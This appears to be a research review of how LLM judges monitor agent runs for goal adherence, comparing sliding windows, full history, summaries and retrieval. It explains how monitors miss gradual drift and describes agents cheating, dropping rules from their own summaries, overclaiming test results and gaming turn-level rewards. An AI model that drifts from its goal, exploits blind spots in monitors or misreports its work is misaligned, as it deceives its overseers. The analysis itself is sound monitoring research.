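| Steady | Measured | 19.6% | 13.6% | 19.6% |
| Drifting | True | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Drifting | Measured | 10.8% | 13.6% | 28.4% |

The steady agent appears to improve and then relapse. The drifting agent gets worse at a constant pace, but its measured violations rise only slightly at first and then more than double. Someone reading that curve would look for a cause late in the run, even though the agent had been drifting from the start.

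A developer can check for this by showing the judge the whole run and asking for ratings in two ways. The judge first rates all the steps together, then rates each step in a separate request, with that step copied out after the run. If the two sets of ratings differ more in the middle than at the ends, the judge is probably overlooking steps in the middle. Copying out the step may also solve part of the problem. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues added a second copy of a mathematics problem at the end of an 8,000-token text, all nine models came within 4 points of their usual accuracy with the problem placed at the end. But at 64,000 tokens, two of the four older models they retested were still 10 and 12 points short.

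## What can a judge that sees only the last few steps not notice?

A judge with a sliding window cannot notice a step once enough later steps have pushed it out of the window. A judge with full history may overlook a step in the middle of the run, but still has it in its input. How much this matters depends on how the designer sets up the window and on how the agent departs from its goal.

### How a window moves

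A sliding window has a length, k, and a stride, the number of steps it moves each time. With a length of five and a stride of one, the judge rates step 30 with steps 26 to 29 in view, then step 31 with steps 27 to 30. Some systems use a longer stride and have the judge assess a block of steps at once, which takes fewer requests.

*VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark by Meituan's LongCat team for agents that order food and book travel, cuts each run into windows that overlap by δ turns. The stride is then k − δ, and a run of T turns needs

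1 + (T − k) / (k − δ)

windows, rounded up. With ten-turn windows and an overlap of two, 40 turns take five windows.

If the judge rates every step in a block, the number of earlier and later steps it sees differs for each one. In non-overlapping blocks of ten, it sees nine later steps and no earlier ones when rating the first step, and the reverse when rating the tenth. The adherence curve then mixes prefix and hindsight ratings in a pattern that repeats every ten steps, which could be mistaken for a change in the agent.

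A cut can also separate an action from its result. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) avoids this by ending a window at the first safe point after a minimum length, or at a maximum length if there is none. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) rates actions in adaptive groups, because a fixed window can include irrelevant steps and miss later evidence.

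The original goal stays in the judge's prompt, but instructions the user adds later disappear with the steps around them unless the designer copies those instructions into every window.

*VitaBench* solves this with a checklist. Its simulated users reveal their wishes gradually, but people listed each task's requirements in advance, such as a restaurant within 500 metres. The judge sees this list with every window and keeps a running record of which requirements the agent has met. The table compares the judge's verdicts on task success with human labels.

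| What the judge had | Runs it passed | Correct verdicts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows and checklist | 20% | 95% | 0.83 |
| Whole run and checklist | 19% | 90% | 0.60 |
| Windows only | 91% | 22% | 0.02 |
| Whole run only | 82% | 32% | 0.07 |

Without the checklist, the judge passed most of the failed runs, and showing it the whole run barely helped. The checklist evidently helped more than extra history did. The advantage of windows over the whole run is less certain, because the gap is five points and this part of the benchmark has only 100 tasks.

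The checklist would need to change before it could work for adherence, because once the agent satisfies an item, that item stays marked as satisfied. In the invented trading run, "invests mainly in low-emission companies" is true at step 1. The judge would still count it as satisfied at step 40, when 83% of the money is going to polluters.

### How much drift fits into a window

Suppose that an agent's behaviour shifts by d percentage points at each step. A window of k steps contains k − 1 such shifts, so the total change visible to the judge is

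d(k − 1)

In the trading run, d is 2, so a five-step window shows a change of 8 points. If the judge notices only changes above 20 points, it needs

2(k − 1) > 20

which means a window of at least 12 steps. The five-step window will never show more than 8 points, however long the agent keeps drifting. A judge with full history has a 22-point change in front of it by step 12 and a 78-point change by step 40. If the agent drifted by only half a point per step, the window would have to be 42 steps long.

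Real behaviour also fluctuates, which makes short windows even less informative. Suppose that the agent's purchases vary randomly around the trend with a standard deviation of 5 points. Someone who fits a straight line to the k shares in the window can estimate the drift per step with a standard error of

5 / √(k(k² − 1) / 12)

This is 1.6 points for five steps and 0.4 points for twelve, so a true decline of 2 points per step is hard to distinguish from no decline over five steps but clear over twelve.

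A good reply to this argument is that the judge doesn't need to notice a change, because it knows the goal. If an agent told to cut emissions puts 17% of its money into low-emission stocks, it is doing badly whatever it did before, and the judge can work that out from a single step.

So the derivation limits the judge only when the goal sets no clear level. If the agent's goal were to balance emissions against returns, someone could defend a low-emission share of 95%, 60% or perhaps even 17%. The judge would have to compare the latest purchases with earlier ones to see that the agent had changed its interpretation of the goal. An agent's interpretation of instructions such as "keep the report concise" or "avoid unnecessary risks" could drift in the same way.

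An experiment by He and colleagues seems at first to show that single steps are not enough. They used runs in which an attacker steers the agent towards something like deleting logs or installing a backdoor, but every step uses legitimate tools. They tried nine measures of individual steps, including the uncertainty of a model's predictions, with three different models. The best combination reached an AUC of 73%. (AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a random drifting example above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.)

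The researchers then had a model score the same runs on whether the agent had kept to its permitted role, its goal and the available evidence. The AUC rose to between 97% and 99%. He and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many steps. However, the new scores also took the agent's task into account, unlike the nine measures. A judge that sees one step and the goal might do much better than 73%, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra steps.

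### What a judge needs to see

A judge needs different information to recognize different kinds of departure from a goal. The table gives an example of each kind and what happens when the judge sees only the last five steps.

| Departure | Example | Does the window hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on sight | An agent with orders to cut emissions buys shares in a coal company | No |
| Wrong given an earlier instruction or promise | A client rules out one company at step 8, and the agent buys its shares at step 30 | Yes, unless every window includes the instruction |
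| Wrong as a total | An agent with a $10,000 limit for market data spends $400 on it at each of 30 steps | Yes, unless the results show a running total |
| Wrong by omission | An agent that should report to its client every ten steps never does | Yes |
| Small steps with a large sum | An agent that should correct one setting reviews the whole file, then the folder, then other teams' folders | Partly, depending on how clearly the goal sets a limit |

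The judge always sees the coal purchase, because the window includes the step being judged. This may be why recall in *StepShield* barely depended on the number of earlier steps. Its rogue agents turn harmful at one marked step, for example by sending passwords to an outside server, and a judge can often recognize such an action without knowing what came before.

Later instructions are fairly easy to keep in view because the record marks which messages came from the user, so software can copy them into every window. The agent's own promises are harder to keep in view because a model has to recognize them as commitments. For example, if the agent writes at step 12 that it will hold a stock until the end of the year, that promise may be one sentence in a long explanation.

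In the market-data example, the agent exceeds its limit at step 26. The judge sees five payments that add up to $2,000, so nothing it sees shows that the agent has exceeded the limit. A few lines of code could add up the payments more reliably than any judge, if the designer knows in advance which totals matter.

Omissions are harder to detect because a short window will often contain a gap even when the agent is following its instructions. An agent that reports every ten steps, as required, will leave half of all five-step windows without a report. Flagging every such window would make half of the judge's verdicts on this agent false alarms, but flagging none would miss an agent that never reports. The judge has to see at least ten steps to tell whether the agent has skipped a report. The same problem arises with trading agents that inherit the wrong stocks and fail to sell them.

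He et al. describe a related case in which the agent finishes its task and then keeps working. Once the steps that completed the task are outside the judge's window, the extra work can look like ordinary progress.

They also mention agents that are asked to correct one setting but review far more of the computer's configuration. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, so the last five may look reasonable together. But the judge still sees the original request, which should make it suspicious if the agent is reading other teams' files. If the request had been to "sort out the configuration problems", the judge would have much less reason for suspicion.

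### Does a window full of drift make the next step look normal?

At step 40 of the trading run, a five-step window contains low-emission shares of 25%, 23%, 21%, 19% and 17%. If the judge treats the agent's recent behaviour as a guide to what is acceptable, the last purchase will look normal. The judge's standard would then fall as the agent drifted, and the adherence curve could stay almost flat. A judge with the full history would also see the 95% share at step 1.

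Something like this appears to happen to agents, since many that take over a drifted run continue in the wrong direction. But an agent continuing a pattern is different from a judge approving of it. Many of those agents could still identify the right goal, so a model may be able to recognize drift even while continuing it.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether drifted steps make judges more lenient towards the next one. The nearest evidence comes from *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for judges of whole runs. Judges often failed to penalize a safety violation at the end of a run if the agent had behaved well until then, an effect the paper calls "compliance inertia". The paper presents this as a qualitative observation, so it is unclear how common the effect is.

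If adherence judges have the same weakness, full history could make them too lenient towards an agent that starts well and drifts later. A sliding window would prevent this by removing the good early steps. It is therefore hard to predict whether full history or a sliding window would produce more lenient ratings late in a drifting run.

An experimenter could test this directly in the trading simulation by having the judge rate the same purchase twice, once after four faithful steps and once after four drifted ones, with the same goal in the prompt. The correct rating would be the same in both cases, so a higher rating after the drifted steps would mean that seeing only those steps made drift look normal to the judge.

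### A windowed judge for phone agents

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* measured how accurately a judge with a sliding window assessed task success, rather than adherence. The researchers collected 931 runs in which four agents attempted 289 tasks in Android apps. Two to four people labelled each run a success or a failure, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time. The researchers tested six judging methods with five models.

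The windowed judge is the A3 mode that checks for sub-goals, and it passes a run only if it finds them all. A3's other mode receives only the last screenshot and a list of the elements on it. The researchers' own simple judge receives the actions and up to 48 screenshots from across the run, enough to include every screenshot in 98.7% of runs.

| Model | A3, last screenshot | A3, sliding window | Simple judge, up to 48 screenshots |
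|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.5% | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.4% | 78.1% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.8% | 83.7% | 90.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.1% | 81.9% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 81.3% | 86.0% |

The windowed judge was 3 to 13 points less accurate than the simple judge, and only the gap for GLM-4.6V could plausibly be due to chance. It was not much better than the judge that saw only the last screenshot. With GPT-5-mini, the windowed judge used 18,800 tokens per run, compared with 3,500 for the simple judge.

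With that model, the windowed judge accepted only 64% of the successful runs, while the simple judge accepted 95%. Part of the problem was that the windowed judge had to find every sub-goal. When the researchers let it pass runs with at least 80% of the sub-goals, it accepted 77% of the successful runs and its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 81.2%, still almost 10 points below the simple judge's. The window may explain some of that gap, but the list of sub-goals, which a model had written, may also contribute.

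A cleaner comparison uses the simple judge alone. Its accuracy was 2 to 7 points lower, depending on the model, when it saw only the last screenshot. With GPT-5-mini and at most eight screenshots spread evenly over the run, its accuracy was 89.6%, almost as high as with 48. This suggests that a few screenshots from across the run can replace most of the full set, although the researchers didn't test the last eight for comparison. Sun and colleagues' judges gained almost nothing from extra screenshots, but they could also read the agent's thoughts, which this judge didn't see by default.

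The researchers also examined the runs that at least four of the five existing judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs. The most common cause, in 12 of them, was that the judges relied too much on the last screenshot. In one run, the agent created a folder as instructed and then went to a different location. The final screenshot didn't show the folder, so the judges decided the agent had failed.

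Two of the five methods give the judge a record of the whole run, so at least one judge with access to the earlier steps must have made each of these mistakes.

The windowed judge of task success was too strict with most models, but a windowed judge of adherence may well be too lenient. The success judge needs proof that the agent did something, so it rejects the run when that proof is outside its view. An adherence judge looks for signs that the agent did something wrong, and is likely to give the step a good rating if it can't see them.

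### Ten turns at a time

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, used a windowed judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to rate the individual turns of agents that edit film trailers. The judge reads consecutive blocks of ten turns. It always gets the original task and a limited selection of earlier turns, with a note wherever the system has left something out. It doesn't see the agent's private reasoning.

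The judge gives each turn +1 for progress that the record supports, 0 for routine work, or −1 for a demonstrated error. It can also abstain if it lacks the evidence to decide. It rates every turn three times, and the final rating is the average of the votes that aren't abstentions.

Letting the judge abstain would also be useful for adherence ratings. A judge that has to give a number will give one even when the relevant instruction is outside its window, and readers of the curve can't tell that the rating was a guess. If the judge abstained, the gap in the curve would at least show where it needed more history.

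The rules also require the judge to cite only evidence from the turn it is rating or earlier turns. But it can see the later turns in the block, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these may still influence its ratings.

The experiment tested the ratings by training an agent on them rather than comparing them with human labels. One version of the agent was rewarded only for the quality of its finished work. Two others were also rewarded for well-rated turns. One received this extra reward throughout the 50 training updates, while for the other its weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30.

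| Training | Average score | Turns per run | Runs cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Finished work only | 0.413 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Turn ratings throughout | 0.334 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| Turn ratings phased out | 0.447 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

The agent that used the turn ratings early in training did best, so the ratings were useful at first. But when the ratings kept their full weight, they continued to rise while the quality of the finished work fell. The agent spent more and more turns gathering evidence from the footage and often ran out of budget before delivering anything.

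Looking at another piece of footage is sensible for an editor, and in a block of ten turns it may well deserve a good rating. The agent fails by inspecting footage too many times without producing a result, which is hard to see in a short window. The judge's rule against repetition applied only when the agent ran the same command three times in a row and got the same result, so an agent could avoid it by looking at different frames.

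This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't include a judge with full history. Such a judge might have rewarded the same behaviour if told to rate each turn's usefulness separately. Training also pushes an agent towards behaviour the judge overrates, so the problem may be milder when a judge only monitors an agent. A designer could easily reduce the risk by telling the judge how many turns the agent has used, how many it has left and whether it has delivered anything yet.

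## How can a summary hide a slow departure from the goal?

A judge that reads a summary still has some information about step 1 when it rates step 400, unlike a judge that sees only a sliding window of recent steps. But another model has already selected what the summary includes. If an agent departs from its goal gradually, the summary may omit the departure because no single step looked important enough to include.

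### Who writes the summary, and from what

In the simplest method, a model reads all the earlier steps in one pass and condenses them into one summary. That model can compare step 1 with step 39, but it must process the same long input that a judge with full history would.

Other systems describe each step separately and join the descriptions. *DigiData* (2025), a dataset for training and testing phone agents, does this for its judge, which also gets the first and last screens. No step disappears entirely, but a model that describes one step at a time can't detect a trend. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* isolates the steps even more, because its system, CRATE, infers what each action did from the screen before it, without looking at the screen after. The judge therefore reads a predicted effect, and if a tap missed its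 button, the description may still report that the tap worked. But CRATE also describes what is relevant on the screen before each action, so the judge may notice the mistake from the next step's description or from the final screen, which it sees directly.

The third method is to update a running summary. Agents already do this for themselves when their context window fills up, and developers call it compaction. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the harness usually has the agent's own model write the summary, then discards the old context and lets the agent continue from the summary.

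A judge that reads these ready-made summaries is missing the same information as the agent. If the summary omits a client's instruction not to buy a certain company's shares, neither the agent nor the judge will have it. A separate model that summarizes the original record could still include the instruction.

The reports that agents write for their users leave out even more. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that, across 5,115 coding sessions, the agent's report referred to 9.4% of its actions on average. Most of this omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Still, a judge that relied on such a report would have almost no information about most steps.

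### Two summaries of the trading run

Both of these invented summaries cover all 40 steps of the trading run.

> The agent has managed the portfolio for 40 quarters under its mandate to cut emissions. Each quarter it reviewed prices and company news, invested its full budget and explained its choices. It bought shares in low-emission companies throughout and added other holdings to keep the portfolio balanced. Its strategy never changed abruptly.

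> The agent spent 95% of the quarter's budget on low-emission companies at step 1, 77% at step 10, 57% at step 20, 37% at step 30 and 17% at step 40. It spent the rest on profitable polluters, and said it did so to balance the portfolio. The client had not told it to change course.

The two summaries are about equally long. Nearly everything in the first is true, yet it hides the drift almost completely. Anyone who reads the second can see the drift immediately.

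A summary can hide a slow departure by leaving out small deviations. The low-emission share falls by 2 points at each step, so a summarizer that ignores changes of less than 5 points will ignore all 39 of them, which add up to 78 points. A running summary is especially prone to this because the model that updates it sees the old summary and the latest steps, and the latest steps always look much like the ones before.

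The first summary also replaces numbers with words. The phrase "mostly low-emission" would fit every purchase from step 1, at 95%, to step 23, at 51%. "Bought shares in low-emission companies throughout" is still true at step 40. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) gives an example from pharmacology. A summary that describes a drug as effective against several related enzymes keeps the gist of a list of measurements but loses the values that distinguish one enzyme from another.

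Numbers alone are not enough, because a summary can also lose the order of events. Over the whole run, 56% of the money went to low-emission companies. The total would be the same if the agent had started at 17% and improved to 95%, or had stayed at 56% throughout. *KVMem* (2026), which proposes a way to keep an agent's full history available, expresses the general problem as

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

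where C is the summarizer and H₁ and H₂ are two different histories. No judge can recover the difference from the summary. If the goal and the action under judgement are also the same, paired discrimination between the two runs has to be zero, just as it was when Mohammadi's judge saw identical replies. A developer can test for this by reversing the order of the purchases and checking whether the summary changes.

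Finally, the first summary reports the agent's purpose instead of its actions. "To keep the portfolio balanced" is the agent's explanation for buying shares in polluters. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar substitution. A coding agent ran a startup test that used a simulated client and finished in 19 milliseconds. It then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, which was far more than the test had shown, and the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

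A summarizer can turn such a claim into an apparent fact. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case analysis of compaction in coding agents, points out that a summary restates the agent's situation in another voice, which can change which statements seem settled. One remedy it mentions is to label carried-over statements as earlier claims rather than verified facts.

At step 40 the judge still has the original goal and the purchase it is rating, which should be enough for a low rating. But the first summary also describes the agent as following a balanced strategy, which may make the judge more lenient. A window leaves out the early steps without adding such a description. If the goal sets no clear level, the judge also needs the earlier purchases, which the first summary omits.

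### Five rounds of summarizing

If each of five rounds of summarizing keeps a detail with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the detail survives all five with probability

0.8⁵ = 0.33

Suppose a model updates the trading agent's summary after steps 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35. When the judge rates step 40, the records of the earliest purchases have been summarized five times, while the records of the latest ones still appear word for word.

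| Steps | Low-emission share | Rounds | Chance that a given figure survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 95% to 83% | 5 | 33% |
| 8–14 | 81% to 69% | 4 | 41% |
| 15–21 | 67% to 55% | 3 | 51% |
| 22–28 | 53% to 41% | 2 | 64% |
| 29–35 | 39% to 27% | 1 | 80% |
| 36–39 | 25% to 19% | 0 | 100% |

The figures from when the agent followed its goal are the most likely to be missing. If the model summarized the original steps afresh each time, every figure up to step 35 would have the same 80% chance.

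The judge needs only one early figure to detect the fall, though. If the seven figures from steps 1–7 survived independently, there would be a 94% chance that at least one was left. But a summarizer that replaces a list of purchases with "mostly low-emission" loses all seven at once. When the figures are lost together like this, the chance that any survive stays close to 33%.

Zahn and Chana tested how well project decisions survive repeated summarization. They scattered 20 decisions, such as a retry limit of 7 instead of the usual 3, through an 88-turn conversation. A model summarized the conversation, then summarized the result after more work. On average, 91% of the decisions were still correct after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. The second and third rounds kept 68% and 74% of what was left, so a constant retention rate of 0.8 per round is a reasonable rough guess for this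 experiment. The model carried on with the usual defaults and didn't indicate that anything was missing.

These results depend heavily on how much the text shrinks, and after three rounds it was 31 times shorter. The paper also promotes a database as an alternative to summaries, and one of its results looks doubtful. It reports that a model correctly answered 40% of just 20 questions about a set of 2,000 facts, using a summary of about 3,000 characters. A summary that long has room for only about 54 of those facts at their original length.

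Salle and colleagues studied much longer runs, in which agents had to rebuild a program from scratch. Three rules prohibited copying the original program, using the internet, and deriving the new program from the original or wrapping it. These rules appeared only in the first message, so after a compaction the agent had them in context only if its summary repeated them. The first summary lacked an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65, although the summarizing prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

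The first round kept 69% of the rules, and 36% remained after ten. If every round had kept 69%, less than 3% would have survived ten rounds, so the simple formula greatly underestimates survival here. Differences between models probably explain much of this, because a rule that survives the first round may have been summarized by a model that drops few rules. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73.

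An adherence judge would still have those three rules, because they are part of the assigned task. Instructions that a user adds later are more likely to be lost. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions and checked whether the next summary kept them. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues explain that a summarizer keeps what the agent needs in order to continue, and an agent can continue without its restrictions. An adherence judge would need those restrictions, even though a judge of task success might not.

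The study also considered whether losing the rules led agents to cheat, but the cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss doesn't explain how it started. The paper suggests that cheating could instead lead agents to leave rules out of their summaries, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it. If so, an agent's own summaries would be least reliable when it has already departed from its goal.

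Some information is lost more slowly. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), most models used as data-analysis agents kept 92% to 100% of the values they had computed each time they rewrote their memory. At 92% per round, 66% of the values would remain after five rounds. But these agents needed the values to finish their task, which is a good reason for a summary to include them. A trading agent that has drifted doesn't need a record of what it bought at step 1, so its summaries may leave that out.

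### Checking a summary against the next steps

The usual checks compare a summary with its source text, but they don't show which omissions will matter later. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way around this limitation for agents that compact their history. Such an agent normally waits for the summary and then continues from it. If the summary omits a fact, all the agent's later steps are consistent with the faulty summary, so nothing reveals the error.

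In Slipstream, the agent continues working from its full history while the same model writes the summary. During that time the agent takes an average of 2.1 steps for web research and 3.7 for coding, none of them influenced by the summary. A judge then gives the summary two scores from 0 to 10, one for whether it supports the plan the agent is following in those steps and one for whether it contains the facts they rely on. If their average is below 7, the system repairs the summary before the agent uses it.

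The paper gives three examples of what can go wrong without the check.

| Error | Full history | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted fact | Tom is a partly verified answer, while Declan and Brian are still unverified | Only Declan and Brian remain to be checked | The agent never verifies Tom, the correct answer |
| Altered detail | The 18-inch-tall performer is Tom Thumb | The performer is Jeffrey Hudson | The agent researches the wrong person |
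| Changed intent | Remove a function's calls from one file and leave another file alone | Remove the function everywhere | The agent breaks the code and the tests fail |

The judge rejected 1.0% to 3.5% of summaries in web research and 5.4% to 8.5% in coding. About 90% of the failures were omissions. The true error rate could be higher or lower than the rejection rate.

Slipstream raised the agents' success rate in all twelve combinations of model, task and compaction threshold, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 22.0% to 30.8%, with a small model on coding tasks. Running the summarizer in parallel without the judge did not produce a similar improvement, so the gain came from checking and repairing the summaries. Correcting so few summaries could help this much because each run has several. If a run had five and the judge rejected 7% of them independently, about 30%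 of runs would contain at least one rejected summary. The coding agents compacted their history at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so the benefit may be smaller for agents that compact less often.

The experiment tests whether a summary is useful to the agent that continues the work, not whether it lets a judge rate that work correctly, and these are very different when the agent is drifting. The trading agent's next purchases don't depend on the 95% at step 1, so the check would accept a summary that omits it. The check might also penalize a better summary. If the summary listed "restore the low-emission share" as unfinished business and the agent kept buying polluters, the plan would not match the agent's next steps, and the score would drop.

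A similar check could work for judges if it replaced the agent's next steps with questions an adherence judge has to answer, such as how the latest purchases compare with the first ones. The developer would then test whether the summary leads to the same answers as the full record.

### What a field for the goal contains

Many summaries have a fixed format with a field for the agent's goal, which seems ideal for rating adherence. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about what such a field contains in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*. To predict how well a coding agent would do on a large set of tasks after testing it on only a few, they had DeepSeek-V4-Flash summarize past runs in four fields: the task goal, the context explored, the edits executed and an overview of the path taken.

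The researchers converted each field into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the embeddings of the task description and the agent's submitted code. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The last column shows how much further apart the field's embeddings were, on average, when one run at a task succeeded and another failed than when two runs had the same outcome.

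| Field | Similarity to the task | Similarity to the submitted code | Extra distance between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task goal | 0.776 | 0.532 | 0.003 |
| Context explored | 0.502 | 0.533 | 0.010 |
| Edits executed | 0.530 | 0.670 | 0.020 |
| Path overview | 0.468 | 0.441 | 0.013 |

The goal field closely tracks the task text and barely differs between successes and failures. The summarizer had the task description in its input, so it could fill in this field without using any record of what the agent did. An adherence judge already has the goal, so a paraphrase of it adds nothing. It could also mislead a judge that took "Goal: reduce the portfolio's emissions" as a finding about the agent's behaviour.

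The study doesn't prove that goal fields would miss drift, though. The agents in these runs were presumably all trying to solve the task, so even a perfect description of their goal would resemble the task text and be the same for successes and failures. The summarizer was also told not to infer whether the work was correct, which helps explain the small distances in the last column. The summaries did contain useful information, since the average error in predicted success rates rose from 4.1 to 5.4 percentage points when the researchers stopped using them to choose the test tasks.

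A fairer test would use runs with known drift and a summarizer that sees the actions but not the assigned goal, so that it has to infer the goal from the agent's purchases. If it wrote "maximize profit" for the last ten quarters, the summary would give the judge information that the assignment doesn't contain.

### Judging from summaries and from fuller records

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared several judges on runs by agents that operate websites. Experts labelled 1,302 runs, 1,106 of which served as the test set. The judges decided whether the agent had succeeded, so the results concern task success, not adherence.

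| Judge | Model | Main input | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNetNav | Llama 3.3 | Summary of the changes from page to page | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Simplified judge | Llama 3.3 | Actions, reasoning and final page as text | 67.7% | 79.0% |
| Simplified judge | GPT-4o | Actions, reasoning and final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| AER | GPT-4o | Actions, reasoning and caption of the final screen | 67.7% | 71.9% |
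| AER | GPT-4o | Actions, reasoning and final screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |

NNetNav, the judge that read summaries, was the most lenient. For every 100 successful runs in the test set, it accepted about 75 failed ones, compared with 38 for the simplified judge based on the same model. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because the two judges also had different prompts. NNetNav rated each run from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success, while the simplified judge chose directly between success and failure, so some of the leniency could come from the cut-off. The simplified judge didn't have the full history either, since it saw none of the intermediate pages.

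The two AER judges make a cleaner comparison, and replacing the final screenshot with a caption made almost no difference. However, captioning one screen is much easier than summarizing a whole run. The GPT-4o judges differ in recall, but their prompts again differ too, so the gap can't be attributed to the input.

A newer paper, *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), tested whether web agents base their answers on what they saw or make up plausible ones. The same judge assessed the same runs either directly from the screenshots or by checking the agent's claims against text and relevant visual details it had first extracted from them. It agreed with human labels in 89% to 97% of cases with the extract, but in only 58% to 72% with the screenshots alone. The extract's advantage held for runs of all lengths.

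This is the best evidence that condensing the record can help a judge. It fits the finding by Wan and colleagues that irrelevant screenshots distract a judge even when the decisive one is present. But the extract turns images into text, so the benefit may be smaller for runs that are already text. The judge also had a human-written list of the evidence required for each task, such as a product's price and dimensions, and nobody writes such a list for a departure they don't expect. The extract sometimes failed too. In one run, it left out the visual details of a product photo that supported the agent's answer.

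With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, CRATE judged 93.0% of 116 phone runs correctly, compared with 74.6% for a judge that read the raw run and 91.2% for one that saw little more than the final state. CRATE's lead over the final-state judge was only two runs, so for task success, most of the benefit may have come from removing the earlier screens rather than from describing them well. A judge of adherence, however, needs to know what happened before the final state.

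Summaries could be more useful for judging adherence than these success results suggest. In the trading run, a five-step window never shows a change of more than 8 points, and a judge with full history has to work out the trend from 40 lists of purchases spread over 120,000 tokens. The second summary shows a fall of 78 points in about 50 words. Summaries can also work better than windows in practice. *TRAJDEBUG* found that errors were harder to locate when simple truncation replaced compressed history. The evidence from human raters is less favourable, since raters who read a summary of a conversation agreed less about relevance than those who read all of it.

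How well a summary works therefore depends heavily on what the summarizer is told to record. *GenMem* (2026), a memory system for agents, asks the summarizer for a numbered list of steps, the decisive steps and the concrete evidence, and forbids it to invent anything. The numbered list would preserve the order of events, but asking for decisive steps is a poor way to find drift that happens without any. For the trading agent, a better instruction would be to record the same measurement at regular intervals, such as the low-emission share every five steps. If the designer doesn't know in advance what to measure, the summary can at least give step numbers so the judge can look up the original record.

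## Can a judge read less without losing the decisive evidence?

A summary that gives step numbers is more useful if the judge can open those steps. Several recent systems store the whole run outside the judge's input and let the judge fetch the parts it needs. This keeps each request short and every step available, but the judge has to decide which steps to read.

### One screenshot at a time

Wan and colleagues, who found that extra screenshots distract a judge even when the decisive one is present, designed SeekJudge to avoid putting many screenshots in one request. It divides the work among four agents, which can all run on the same model:

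1. The Condense agent compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed.
2. The Ground agent takes the raw action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and names the button or field that it hit.
3. The Seek agent reads the resulting text timeline of the run. If the timeline contains enough evidence, it gives its ratings. Otherwise it picks a screenshot and writes a question about it.
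4. The Analyze agent sees only that screenshot and that question, and answers in text. The Seek agent adds the answer to its notes and decides again whether it knows enough, for at most eight rounds.

SeekJudge includes at most two screenshots in each request. For a run with 52 screenshots, its largest request had about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for OS-Themis, another multi-agent judge, and 80,000 for CUAJudge. If the trends continued, CUAJudge's largest request would reach 128,000 tokens at about 90 screenshots, and SeekJudge's at about 700.

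Wan and colleagues compared the judges on 278 runs in which humans had labeled the outcome and each of the 5,634 steps. The F1 for runs measures how well a judge recognizes successful runs. The F1 for steps measures how well it finds the faulty steps, which numbered only about 500. One of the judges is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Judge | Model | Precision, runs | Recall, runs | F1, runs | F1, faulty steps |
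|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 70.3% | 77.9 | – |
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 90.3% | 74.9 | 45.7 |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B, trained for this job | 68.6% | 80.8% | 74.2 | 38.0 |
| SeekJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.6% | 96.4% | 71.3 | 27.3 |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 78.6% | 60.7% | 68.5 | 37.9 |
| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.0% | 62.1% | 66.7 | 21.2 |
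| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.3% | 51.5% | 59.8 | 15.5 |

A human expert who judged the same runs reached an F1 of 82.2. The expert's precision, recall and accuracy imply that 145 runs succeeded and 133 failed. A judge that accepted every run would therefore have an F1 of 68.6 (290 / 423), which is as good as CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini.

So lenient judges get higher F1 scores here, and SeekJudge is lenient. By the same arithmetic, SeekJudge-9B and CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini were both right on about 71% of the runs, but SeekJudge-9B accepted about 54 failed runs, while CUAJudge accepted only about 24. SeekJudge-9B's advantage is clearer on the web runs that Lù and colleagues collected, where its precision was about the same as CUAJudge's (74% versus 75%) and its recall was far higher (79% versus 54%).

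Wan and colleagues also removed parts of SeekJudge, using the DeepSeek and Gemini pair.

| What the judge had | F1, runs | F1, faulty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full timeline and questions about screenshots | 74.9 | 45.7 |
| Full timeline only | 72.6 | 38.7 |
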